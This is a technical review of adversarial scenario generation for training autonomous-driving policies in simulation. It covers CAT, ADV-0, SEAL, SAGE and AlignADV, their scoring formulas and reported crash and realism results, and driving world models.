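# Continual Training of Driving Policies on Generated Adversarial Scenarios

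## What the training loop is and why it is used

Adversarial scenario training is a method for improving the software that drives an autonomous vehicle. A second program, the generator, alters recorded traffic so that the driving software is likely to crash in it. The software trains on the altered traffic in a simulator and learns to avoid those crashes. The generator then looks for traffic that makes the improved version crash, and the cycle repeats. Most of the published experiments are small simulator studies that use a few hundred short traffic scenarios.

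### Driving policies and how they learn

The driving policy is the part of the software that learns. It is a function that turns what the vehicle observes into steering and speed commands, or into a planned path. The vehicle it controls is called the ego vehicle. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical policy, and later studies use its method, Closed-loop Adversarial Training (CAT), as their baseline. The policy's input is a list of numbers: the ego vehicle's speed, heading and steering, the distance and direction of the next two checkpoints on its route, and the readings of 72 simulated laser beams with a range of 50 metres. Its output is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake.

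Reinforcement learning trains such a policy by trial and error. At each time step the traffic is in some state, the policy picks an action, and the simulator computes the next state along with a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Zhang and colleagues reward the distance the ego vehicle advances along its lane, subtract 1 if it hits another vehicle and subtract 10 if it leaves the road. The sum of the rewards over a scenario is the return. Training changes the policy's parameters, written θ, so that the average return goes up:

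$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{k}\,r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

Here k counts the time steps of a scenario, s is the state, a is the action and r is the reward. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The penalty for a crash is only 1, but a crash also ends the scenario, so the policy earns no further reward for progress. The balance between the reward terms matters because a policy can avoid most crashes by barely moving. Researchers therefore report both the crash rate and route completion, the share of the planned route that the ego vehicle covers.

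Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of human drivers and needs no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to give high probability to whatever the human did in each recorded state. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo and Google, describes two weaknesses. Small errors carry the vehicle into states that the recordings do not cover, where the policy has learned nothing useful (a problem called covariate shift). Training also gives the policy no explicit information that a collision is worse than any other departure from human driving. Lu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and a simple reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road edge. On the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving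 the road) than imitation alone. It also beat reinforcement learning alone, which produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

Studies of the adversarial loop mostly use reinforcement learning. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduced ADV-0, explains that imitation learning assumes a fixed dataset, whereas a policy under attack must learn to recover from situations its own actions helped cause.

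### Simulators and recorded traffic

A policy can learn from its own crashes only in closed-loop simulation, where its actions determine what happens to the ego vehicle next. In an open-loop test, the policy only predicts a path at each recorded moment, and the recording continues unchanged regardless of the prediction. The literature also uses "closed loop" to describe a training cycle in which the policy's latest behaviour influences the choice of traffic, and CAT is closed-loop in both senses.

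Many of the experiments run in MetaDrive, an open-source simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced in the paper *MetaDrive*. It gives up photorealistic images for speed and reaches up to 300 frames per second on a standard PC, which suits a method that needs many trial drives. MetaDrive can import real traffic, usually from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD). Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, report that the dataset has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, from 1,750 km of roads in six US cities, with a map and the position of every tracked road user ten times a second. They also cut these into 9.1-second scenes, which is why scenarios in the later studies usually last about nine seconds.

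The simulator also has to control the other vehicles. Under log replay, they repeat the recorded movements of human drivers exactly and do not react to the policy. If the policy brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may run into it, and the simulator counts a crash that an attentive driver would have prevented. Lu and colleagues kept their segments to ten seconds partly for this reason, since a drive strays further from the recording the longer it lasts. MetaDrive can replace the replayed vehicles with reactive ones that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead and the speed difference between them. Reactive vehicles avoid these rear-end crashes, but they all follow the same simple rule instead of recorded human behavior.

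### Why recorded driving is not enough

Many policies train only on recorded scenes, but ordinary recordings contain few difficult interactions. Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles mostly drive straight at a constant speed, so to assemble WOMD they searched a far larger body of driving for merges, unprotected turns and close encounters. Even scenes selected this way end safely. In the 100 recordings that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, the ego vehicle never collides if it follows its recorded path.

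Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why the rarity of dangerous moments hampers learning. A neural network improves in small steps, and it estimates the direction of each step (the gradient) by averaging over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng assume that only dangerous moments carry information about safety and that ordinary driving adds only noise. They compare the usual estimate with one that discards that noise. Both are right on average, but if dangerous moments make up a share of 10^−r of the data, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 10^r times as large. With one dangerous moment in a million, the learner needs about a million times as many examples for an equally reliable step. The result rests on idealised assumptions, which Liu and Feng expect to hold best at the start of training. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because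 a safer policy runs into danger less often.

Liu and Feng (2022), in an earlier version of the article, estimate that a vehicle that drives as safely as a human would travel about 100 million miles on real roads between fatal events. They add that the policy needs to train on both crashes and near misses, in which it avoids a crash, because the gradient has to reflect what works as well as what fails.

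Training on only the harder recordings helps up to a point. All the methods that Lu and colleagues compared did best when trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. With only the hardest 1%, behaviour cloning did markedly worse than with the full data, because few examples were left to imitate. Generating dangerous traffic removes this shortage of hard scenes, but the policy then learns from a mixture of situations that no real road produces.

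### One round of the loop

Suppose a recording shows a car that stays in the lane next to the ego vehicle throughout. The generator uses the current policy's recent drives in this scene to give the neighbouring car a new path, such as a sudden cut-in, that a human driver might plausibly take and that is likely to end in a collision. The simulator runs the altered scene with the policy in control, and the learning algorithm uses the rewards from that drive to update the policy, whether or not it crashed. Training then moves on to other scenes. By the time it returns to this one, the policy may have learned to brake for the cut-in, in which case the generator has to find a different path. At intervals, the researchers measure crash rate and route completion on a test set of scenarios kept out of training.

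The usual mathematical statement of the aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;J(\theta,f)$$

where f describes how the surrounding traffic behaves and 𝓕 is the set of behaviours that count as realistic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) assigns the inner minimisation to the generator, which looks for the traffic that gives the current policy the lowest return, and the outer maximisation to the policy update. In practice neither side finishes its problem before the other moves. The program alternates between them, a little at a time. The restriction to 𝓕 is essential: without it the generator could simply drop a car in front of the ego vehicle, and the policy would learn nothing from a crash that no driving could avoid.

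The experiments are small compared with this ambition. Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 nine-second scenes, or one hour of recorded traffic, and tested on 100 more. Three years later, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still used 400 training scenes and 100 test scenes for its adversarial driving experiment on Waymo data. The generator can turn each scene into many variants, but they all keep the recorded roads and starting positions.

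### A training distribution that depends on the policy

Let t count the rounds of training and θ_t stand for the policy's parameters in round t. The training distribution q_t specifies which scenarios the policy meets in that round and how often. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, point out that replay of recordings, curricula and adversarial training differ mainly in how they construct this distribution, while the learning step stays the same. With U for the update, the step is

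$$\theta_{t+1}=U(\theta_t,\,q_t)$$

In an adversarial loop a second relation joins it:

$$q_t=G(\theta_t)$$

where G stands for the generator together with any rule for choosing scenes. If the generator itself learns, as in ADV-0, q_t depends on the generator's past as well.

The policy in fact shapes its training data along two routes, and a formula from Ye and colleagues separates them. The probability of a complete drive X is

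$$P(X)=P(s_0)\prod_{k}P(b_k\mid s_k)\;\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\;P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,b_k)$$

in which b_k is what the background vehicles do and π_θ is the policy. The factor π_θ is present in all reinforcement learning. A cautious policy and a fast one get into different situations even when the scenarios are identical, and for that reason the policy's experience changes during training even with a fixed library of scenarios, as Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, observe. The adversarial loop makes the factor for the background vehicles depend on θ too. The other drivers behave as they do because of how this policy drives.

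A falling error shows progress when the training data are fixed, but the crash rate is harder to interpret when the attacks change with the policy. If the attacks get harder as the policy gets better, the crash rate in training can stay flat while the policy improves considerably. It can also fall because the generator has stopped finding new attacks. Testing often has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested each policy on the held-out scenes twice, first with the recorded traffic and then with new attacks that CAT generated against that policy. No two policies face quite the same traffic in the second test, so a difference in crash rate reflects both the driving and the attacks.

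Continual learning means updating one model repeatedly on changing data while trying to keep what it learned before. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier skills caused by training on new data. For example, a policy that practises only emergency braking may get worse at ordinary lane changes. Distribution drift means that the scenarios the generator produces, and how often it produces each one, change over time relative to real traffic.

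### Where the method comes from

The loop developed from earlier work in safety testing and machine learning. In safety testing, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely path to a failure, and applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the search to cars. The system under test stayed fixed in this work. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tended to return unavoidable failures and to repeat the same kinds of failure, and later generators had to correct both problems. In machine learning, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017, which trains a policy against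 an opponent that learns to disturb it. Ma and colleagues tried adversarial training on a single driving scenario in 2018, and in 2019 Wachi trained two surrounding vehicles to attack an ego vehicle that followed fixed rules. Three driving loops followed in 2023, namely CAT, the Stackelberg Driver Model and CLIC. The Stackelberg Driver Model, which Niu, Chen and colleagues presented in *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, treats the policy as the leader and the traffic as the follower in a game. CLIC, by Niu, Xu and colleagues, picks scenarios from an existing library according to how likely the current policy is to crash in them. The methods of 2026 mostly revise one part of this design. ADV-0 retrains the generator as the policy improves. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues for scenarios that the policy can resolve,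 since training on unresolvable ones makes it slower and less likely to finish its route in normal traffic. Ye and colleagues judge a training distribution by how well the policy drives afterwards. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, generate photorealistic scenes for planners that work from camera images.

The question for all of these methods is whether the loop reduces crashes in traffic that it did not generate. A policy that crashes less in its own generator's scenarios may have learned to drive defensively, or it may have learned patterns specific to that generator. Early results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found fewer crashes in held-out recorded traffic after training with CAT. In most settings of the Stackelberg Driver Model, the policy crashed somewhat more often in ordinary simulated highway traffic than a policy trained only in that traffic. Theocharous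 and colleagues trained two planners and found that the benefit in closed-loop tests varied between them, with only a modest gain for one. All of these results come from simulators, so they don't measure crashes per mile on public roads.

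## How traffic scenarios are generated against the current policy

Solving the max-min objective exactly would require finding the worst plausible traffic for the current policy, changing the policy slightly, finding the worst plausible traffic for the changed policy, and repeating this at every step of training. The driving studies all replace this search with methods that need less computation.

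Physics simulators are generally not differentiable, so they don't provide the gradient that would normally be used to shift another car's path in the direction that lowers the policy's return. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* adds that the gradient would have to pass through every step of a long drive. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients from the simulator, but it and the driving policy have opposed rewards and tend to destabilise each other, and the adversary often settles on a few unrealistic attacks. In preliminary experiments, the ADV-0 team tried to train such an adversary from scratch to produce whole paths in recorded traffic, but it did not converge.

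The set 𝓕 of plausible traffic is also a problem because nobody can write it as a formula. Generators instead use a traffic prior, which is a model trained on recordings to predict where a vehicle might go next and how likely each path is. CAT, ADV-0, SEAL and SAGE all start from the same predictor, DenseTNT. Each generator takes a small number of candidate paths for one vehicle and uses a score to pick one. The score must be fast enough to compute many thousands of times. The generators differ mainly in the score and in whether the predictor changes during training.

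### How CAT chooses an attack

Zhang and colleagues first simplify the generator's objective, which is to minimise the policy's return. They assume that the policy always heads for its destination and that a crash ends the scenario. A crash then lowers the return more than anything else the traffic can do, so the search for the worst traffic becomes a search for the most probable path that leads to a crash. A car that blocks the ego vehicle without touching it also lowers the return, but CAT's simplified objective does not account for this.

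Let H stand for the map and the first second of recorded movement, y for a path the other car might take over the next eight seconds, and e for the path of the ego vehicle. CAT splits the probability of a crash scenario into three factors:

$$P(y,e\mid \text{crash},H)\;\propto\;P(y\mid H)\;P(e\mid y,H)\;P(\text{crash}\mid e,y)$$

The split assumes that the ego vehicle responds to the other car while the other car does not respond back.

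The factor P(y | H) is the traffic prior. DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for the other car and attaches a probability to each.

The factor P(e | y, H) describes how the ego vehicle responds. To estimate it, CAT stores the policy's last five drives in each scene and weights each one by how probable the policy's own actions were. It uses these drives rather than a predictor trained on human traffic because a half-trained policy does not drive like a person. The stored drives took place against earlier attacks, so the method in effect assumes that the ego vehicle will do roughly what it did recently, whatever the other car does this time.

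For P(crash | e, y), the program lays each candidate path over each stored drive and checks at every time step, a tenth of a second long, whether the outlines of the two vehicles overlap. If they first overlap at step k, the crash likelihood is 0.99^k. If they never overlap, it is zero. The decay gives less credit to late collisions because predictions become less certain further ahead. With p_i for the prior of candidate i, w_j for the weight of stored drive j and c_ij for the crash likelihood, the score is

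$$\text{score}(y_i)=p_i\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_j\,c_{ij}$$

and CAT picks the candidate with the highest score. Take three candidates and five stored drives of equal weight, 0.2 each:

| Path | Prior | Stored drives it hits | First contact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 of 5 | none | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 of 5 | step 40 | 0.30 × 0.4 × 0.669 ≈ 0.080 |
| C | 0.02 | 5 of 5 | step 20 | 0.02 × 1.0 × 0.818 ≈ 0.016 |

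CAT picks B, although C would have hit the ego vehicle in every stored drive and two seconds sooner. C would have needed a prior of about 0.10 to be picked. CAT can therefore choose a plausible path that might cause a crash over an implausible one that certainly would. The decay has a much weaker effect than the prior, since a collision at the last of the 80 steps still keeps 45% of its value.

The current policy then drives through the scene with path B, and the new drive replaces the oldest of the five. The attack thus adapts to the policy without any change to the generator's parameters.

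Zhang and colleagues measured how often the altered traffic caused a collision in 100 test scenes. CAT caused one in 91% of scenes when the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path, in 86% when it followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and in 69% when a trained reinforcement learning policy drove it. An alternative that predicted the ego vehicle's response with a model of human traffic caused collisions in only 19% of scenes against the trained policy, which supports using stored drives. With one stored drive instead of five, CAT's collision rate against the Intelligent Driver Model fell to 71%.

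CAT's larger advance was its speed. STRIVE, a generator that Davis Rempe and colleagues published in 2022, searches the internal variables of a traffic model by gradient descent. It scored 66% against the trained policy, about as well as CAT, but took 153 seconds per scene compared with CAT's 3.3. Training needs many passes over the scenes, and a single pass over 400 of them would take 17 hours with STRIVE and 22 minutes with CAT.

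### ADV-0 attacks the whole return

CAT's attacker aims only at collisions, while the policy is also learning to make progress and stay on the road. According to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, this mismatch lets a policy become good at avoiding one kind of collision but stay weak elsewhere. ADV-0 therefore gives the attacker the negative of the policy's return as its objective. In one generated scene, another car forces the ego vehicle away from the centre of its lane. The attack counts as successful even without a collision, because the ego vehicle stops making progress and its reward stagnates.

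The attacker's aim has two parts: a low return for the policy, and a distribution of paths that stays close to the traffic prior. A measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence expresses how far the distribution has moved from the prior, and a number τ, the temperature, sets the price of moving. The distribution that balances the two best has a known form:

$$P^{*}(y\mid H)=\frac{1}{Z}\;P_{\text{prior}}(y\mid H)\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\theta,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

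Here J(θ, y) is the policy's return when the other car takes path y. The formula multiplies each path's ordinary probability by a factor that grows as the return falls. The constant Z makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. Z is impossible to compute because it sums over every possible path, and computing J exactly for each one would require a full simulated drive.

ADV-0 avoids both problems by approximation. The generator proposes 32 paths, as in CAT, and a quick formula estimates the return J for each from the policy's last five drives in the scene. The formula adds up the progress along the route, adds 10 points for reaching the destination and subtracts 10 for a crash or for leaving the road. ADV-0 then draws one of the 32 paths at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−J/τ). The prior affects only which paths the generator proposes, so an unlikely path among the 32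 is not penalized further, whereas in CAT a low prior could still have ruled it out.

The estimate is limited because the stored drives are fixed, so a candidate path can change it only by running into one of those drives and cutting it short. It still ranks attacks fairly well. The researchers ran 12,800 full simulations, with 32 candidates in each of 20 scenes at four stages of training and with five random seeds, and compared the true returns with the estimates. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The truly worst candidate ranked first in the estimates 61% of the time and in the top four 84% of the time.

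In the same test, the policy crashed in 57% of the drives and failed in some other way in 8% when scenarios were selected for collisions alone. Selecting by the broader target, estimated return, lowered crashes slightly, to 51%, and raised other failures to 21%. The policy's average return dropped from 34.6 to 29.9, close to the 27.6 reached by fully simulating every candidate.

### How ADV-0 retrains the generator

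A fixed predictor becomes less useful as the policy improves, because it rarely proposes the paths that still defeat the policy. ADV-0 retrains the predictor to propose them more often. It uses preference learning, a technique from language model training in which a model learns from pairs of outputs, one marked as better. The better path is the one with the lower estimated return for the policy. ADV-0 keeps a pair only if the estimates differ by more than 5 points and the paths are more than 2 metres apart, so that noise in the estimates does not determine which path is marked as better.

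Write g for the probability that the current generator gives a path, g₀ for the probability under the original predictor, y₊ for the harder path and y₋ for the easier one. The generator's training minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{g(y_{+})}{g_{0}(y_{+})}-\log\frac{g(y_{-})}{g_{0}(y_{-})}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the generator raises the probability of the harder path, relative to the original predictor, by more than it raises that of the easier one. The constant Z cancels out of the comparison. The original predictor stays frozen as an anchor, and the generator gets a round of retraining after every five updates of the policy.

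The method needs the return estimate to get the ranking right, and the exact values matter less. When the researchers added 10% noise to the estimates, the crash rate of the trained policies rose only from 24.0% to 24.3%. It rose to 27.0% when the estimate counted only collisions.

Selecting paths by estimated return increased collisions more than retraining the predictor did. Against a reinforcement learning policy, paths chosen according to the original predictor's probabilities caused a collision in 12% of scenes. Choosing the path with the lowest estimated return from the same predictor raised this to 36%, and retraining the predictor raised it to 41%. Retraining also increased the share of scenes with rare types of movement from 14% to 25%. A training run on two GPUs took 5.9 hours with ADV-0 and 4.0 hours with CAT.

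### The temperature experiment

The temperature τ controls how strongly ADV-0 concentrates on the worst case. Suppose three candidate paths would give the policy returns of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, on a scale where 1.0 is a good drive. At τ = 0.1, the third path, the most harmful, gets about 95% of the probability, the second about 5% and the first less than 1%. At τ = 5, the shares in the same order are 35%, 33% and 32%, almost the same as drawing uniformly at random. The effect of a given τ depends on the scale of the returns. Raw returns in the experiments were around 40 to 50, and on that scale a one-point gap at τ = 0.1 would make the worse path about 22,000 times as likely.

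The researchers trained policies at several temperatures and got the best results at τ = 0.1. As τ approached zero, the generator always used the worst candidate and the policies did less well. They attribute this to a very aggressive attacker overwhelming the policy early in training, before it has learned anything general. At τ = 5, the attacks no longer reliably exposed the policy's weaknesses, and training resembled practice on randomly varied traffic.

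This result goes against a literal reading of the max-min objective, in which the policy should always face the worst traffic available. A policy that learns from its own attempts seems to need some attacks it can already survive. But the evidence comes from one method in one simulator, and the explanation for the low end is a guess that the experiment did not test separately.

### Opponents that react: SEAL

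In CAT and ADV-0, the attacking car follows its chosen path to the end, whatever the ego vehicle does. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2025) object in *SEAL* that such a car often drives straight at the ego vehicle without trying to avoid a collision, which few human drivers would do. Their method changes both the score and how the attacking car moves.

The score comes from a neural network that predicts two quantities for each candidate path. One is how close the vehicles will come:

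$$f_{\text{coll}}=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\,d_{\min}\right)$$

where d_min is the smallest distance between them in metres. It equals 1 at contact and 0.37 at 8 metres. The other quantity is how far the attack will push the ego vehicle off the path it took last time:

$$f_{\text{diff}}=1-\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_t \Delta_t\right)$$

where Δ_t is the shift in the ego vehicle's position at time step t. SEAL adds the two, so an attack that forces hard braking or a swerve scores well even if nobody crashes. The second term fills up quickly, however. An average shift of half a metre over 80 steps already gives 0.99, so the term separates attacks that change the drive from attacks that do not, and says little about how drastic the change was.

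The attacking car begins on the selected path. Shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger, it switches to a second learned policy that observes the ego vehicle and chooses among one-second manoeuvres, called skills. Stoler and colleagues extracted the skills from simulated drives and labelled them adversarial if they came just before a collision and benign if they stayed safe on the road. The attacker selects from the adversarial ones. In one scene it slows down to let the ego vehicle catch up, then moves away at the last moment, producing a near miss. Stoler and colleagues call the skills human-like, but they were extracted from cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so the resemblance to people is indirect.

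Stoler and colleagues measured realism by comparing the attacker's turning, acceleration and road departures with those of the same cars in the original recordings. The average distance was 0.108 for SEAL and 0.167 for CAT, where lower is better. Collisions were slower in SEAL's scenes, at 2.9 metres per second compared with 4.1 in CAT's. SEAL's attacks were almost as effective. Averaged over the driving policies tested, the ego vehicle reached its goal in 32% of SEAL's scenes and 30% of CAT's.

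### Adjustable aggressiveness: SAGE

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* introduces SAGE, a generator that lets the user adjust the balance between aggression and realism at any time. Stress tests and training runs need different balances, and a generator trained for only one has to be retrained for any other.

It trains two versions of the same predictor by preference learning. One version puts more weight on causing a collision or near miss, the other on ordinary-looking movement. In both, the rules of the map come first: any path that stays on the road and respects the lines beats any path that does not, however effective the second one would be as an attack. Only among permitted paths does the balance of aggression and realism decide. To get a generator in between, SAGE blends the parameters φ of the two networks:

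$$\varphi(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\varphi_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\varphi_{\text{adv}}$$

Averaging the parameters of the two generators works because both started from the same pretrained predictor and have not moved far from it, whereas averaging two neural networks usually gives a useless one. The blended generators scored at least about as well as linear interpolation between the two original generators' scores would predict. At any given level of aggression, their attacks were also more realistic than those produced by mixing the two networks' outputs.

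SAGE's attacks on an ego vehicle that repeats its recorded path succeeded in 16% of scenes at the mildest setting, 50% at the middle setting and 76% at the most aggressive. CAT succeeded in 95% of scenes in the same test, but its paths crossed road lines far more often, with a penalty of 9.1 on the study's scale compared with 1.1 for SAGE. The generator learned to take shortcuts off the road when the researchers removed the map rule from training. With the rule in place, nearly 90% of its paths were permissible, so training with this hard constraint does not guarantee that every path obeys it.

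SAGE's two networks stay fixed while the policy trains. The attacks still change as the policy changes, because the program scores each candidate against the policy's latest driving, and the training schedule gradually raises λ.

The ADV-0 researchers ran all four generators against the same three kinds of driver. The figures are the share of scenes that ended in a collision:

| Source of the traffic | Recorded path | Intelligent Driver Model | Reinforcement learning policy |
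|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, unaltered | – | 19% | 17% |
| CAT | 90% | 43% | 37% |
| SEAL | 59% | 37% | 38% |
| SAGE | 75% | 37% | 35% |
| ADV-0 | 91% | 46% | 41% |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 75% | 70% |

The methods differ much more against a vehicle that cannot react than against a policy that can. The hand-written rule, which bends the other car's path until it meets the ego vehicle, achieves a higher attack rate than every learned generator by using movements no car could make. In SAGE's own tests against a learned policy, the rule's penalty for physically implausible motion was about 114, while CAT, SEAL and SAGE all stayed near 3 or below.

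Which method seems more plausible depends on the measure. In Stoler and colleagues' comparison, SEAL looked more realistic than CAT. In the tests of SAGE against the recorded path, SEAL again behaved more naturally than CAT but crossed road lines more often.

### World models as generators

All four methods produce paths on a map. That suits a policy whose input is a list of distances and speeds, but many newer driving policies work directly from camera images and need a simulator that produces the camera view after each action. A driving world model does this. It is a generative model, usually trained on video, that produces the next camera views from the current view and a planned movement.

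*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes the resulting loop. The policy receives images from several synchronised cameras and outputs an action or a planned path. The simulator moves the ego vehicle to match, and the world model generates the next set of images for the policy. For reinforcement learning, the paper refers to RoXDrive, a published method that keeps the world model frozen while the policy learns from rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying in the centre of the lane. X-World's developers have run their own training workflow from end to end. Their road testers noticed better driving afterwards, but the paper reports no measurements from the road.

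*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a similar experiment with scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. A camera-based policy fine-tuned by reinforcement learning inside the world model had a lower collision rate and completed more scenarios than existing policies. These tests also ran in closed-loop simulation, on scenes kept out of training, so they show progress only in simulated traffic.

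A frozen world model shows the consequences of the policy's actions. Unlike CAT or ADV-0, it does not search for traffic that makes the policy fail, and its traffic does not become harder as the policy improves, so researchers have to add the attack to build an adversarial loop. Theocharous and colleagues add it before training. They reconstruct recorded scenes, turn them into dangerous encounters, and pair each one with an example of how to avoid the collision, which the planner then learns to imitate.

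One reason to prefer imitation here is that it can take less compute. *OPTED* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of trial steps, and that camera-based policies require compute-heavy rendering at every step. OPTED reduces the rendering by using a teacher that does not need images. The policy drives, the teacher labels the situations the policy gets into with the right action, and the policy trains on those labels.

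World models can also underestimate danger, because they learn from recordings in which even risky moments almost always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from shortly before real collisions. The models often generated futures in which no collision took place. A policy trained in such a model would receive rewards for driving that causes crashes on a real road.

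To address this, the researchers also trained on accidents, combining 7,700 clips of routine driving with 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, 6,194 of which show a crash. The standard training loss weights every part of the image equally, so the background dominates it, even though a car about to hit the camera may fill only a small area. They changed the loss to give extra weight to the regions around other road users. The resulting model predicted imminent collisions more accurately and rarely predicted false ones in routine driving. The researchers used it to choose between planned paths but have not trained a policy in it.

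The same model can generate video in which other road users follow chosen paths, which the user specifies by drawing their future positions as boxes in the camera view. For 158 recorded scenes, the researchers took dangerous vehicle and pedestrian movements from STRIVE and rendered them with the model. This suggests a way to combine the two kinds of generator, with a path generator producing the dangerous movements and a world model rendering them as camera video. The combination would require the computation of both. CAT and ADV-0 are practical because they can score scenarios with little computation, but those scores rely on stored drives, which a camera-based policy can provide only after the video has been rendered.

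### What the generators cannot produce

CAT uses one attacking vehicle per scene and steers the others only to keep them from colliding with each other. Zhang and colleagues justify using one attacker by arguing that most accidents involve two parties, but this choice excludes some familiar dangers, such as two cars closing a gap from both sides. ADV-0, SEAL and SAGE also alter only one opponent.

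CAT's attackers are also always vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists move differently, so the method would need another prediction model for them. A policy trained with CAT can therefore encounter thousands of cut-ins but never a person stepping out from behind a parked van. The pedestrian scenes rendered with STRIVE's paths show that such encounters can be generated, but no training loop of this kind has included them yet.

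The four path generators keep the recorded starting positions, so they can only create dangers that a car already in the scene could cause within about eight seconds. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) instead generates the opening scene and keeps the model of driver behaviour unchanged.

The traffic prior also limits which scenarios can be generated. Both CAT's score and the ideal distribution behind ADV-0 include the prior as a factor, so a movement with zero prior probability can never appear, however dangerous it would be. If the recordings contain no one driving the wrong way down a motorway, the predictor will probably not produce such a driver. Retraining in ADV-0 shifts probability towards rare paths, but it starts from the same predictor and remains constrained by it. ADV-0's mathematical guarantee also covers only events that are physically plausible under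 the pretrained predictor.

The scores of CAT and ADV-0 also do not reflect whether any driving could have avoided the crash. *From Attacks to Curricula* tries to address this by restricting its generator to resolvable scenes.

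## Choosing scenarios the policy can learn from

A policy learns nothing from an attack that no driving could survive, so training on it wastes time. Two remedies are to exclude such attacks and to choose among the remaining scenes based on what the policy can currently do.

### Why an unavoidable crash teaches nothing

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing actions. In state s, the direction of improvement is

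$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q(s,a)$$

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after that action. Suppose a crash is now certain and costs the same whatever the policy does. Then Q has the same value c for every action, and the sum becomes c times the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the policy gets no direction in which to improve. In a small batch of drives the terms do not cancel exactly, so these scenes also add noise to the update.

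Unavoidable crashes waste training time, and *From Attacks to Curricula* argues that they also do harm by pushing the policy into overly cautious driving. The network that estimates returns probably generalises from these crashes and predicts one whenever a car travels close alongside, including in the many scenes where a crash would be easy to avoid. Hanging back from other traffic then gets a higher estimated return everywhere.

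A policy with this kind of timidity should complete less of its route. In normal test scenes, policies trained on avoidable attacks covered 77.8% of their route, compared with 75.7% for policies trained on CAT's unrestricted attacks. The difference is in the expected direction but small. The CAT policies also covered slightly more of the route than policies trained on unaltered recordings, so the unavoidable crashes in this experiment did not make policies more timid than ordinary training does.

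### Solvability and the expert who judges it

The formal definition of a solvable scenario asks whether any policy at all can get through it safely:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi,f)\;\ge\;\delta$$

Here Π is the set of all possible policies, J(π, f) is the return of policy π in traffic f, and δ is the lowest return that counts as safe. Nobody can search every policy, so AlignADV, the training method in *From Attacks to Curricula*, replaces the maximum with a single expert driver. A scenario counts as solvable if this expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85% of the route.

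The expert is a set of hand-written rules with privileged information, namely the exact future positions of all other vehicles. It predicts its own path with a simple model of vehicle motion and checks whether its outline will overlap another vehicle's. If it predicts a collision from the front or the side, it brakes hard. If a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates. Otherwise, it matches the speed of the faster traffic nearby and steers along its planned lane.

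"Unsolvable" therefore means that this expert crashed or made too little progress. The expert has no rule for swerving, so a scene that a driver could escape only by changing lanes may wrongly count as unsolvable. It also knows the future, so it can brake for a cut-in before the other car begins to turn. A scene that requires this foresight counts as solvable even if no driver without it could react in time.

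### Training the generator to leave a way out

AlignADV uses the expert's results to retrain the path predictor before policy training starts. DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for the attacking car in each scene, and the expert drives against every one. AlignADV then pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones and marks the solvable path in each pair as better. It skips scenes in which all 32 paths are solvable. If no path is solvable, it prefers the path that let the expert get further before failing.

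The loss function is the one ADV-0 uses to retrain its generator, but here it favours the path the expert can survive over the more harmful one. During policy training, the method still uses CAT's score to pick the attack from the retrained predictor's proposals, so it selects for likely crashes within a safer set of candidates.

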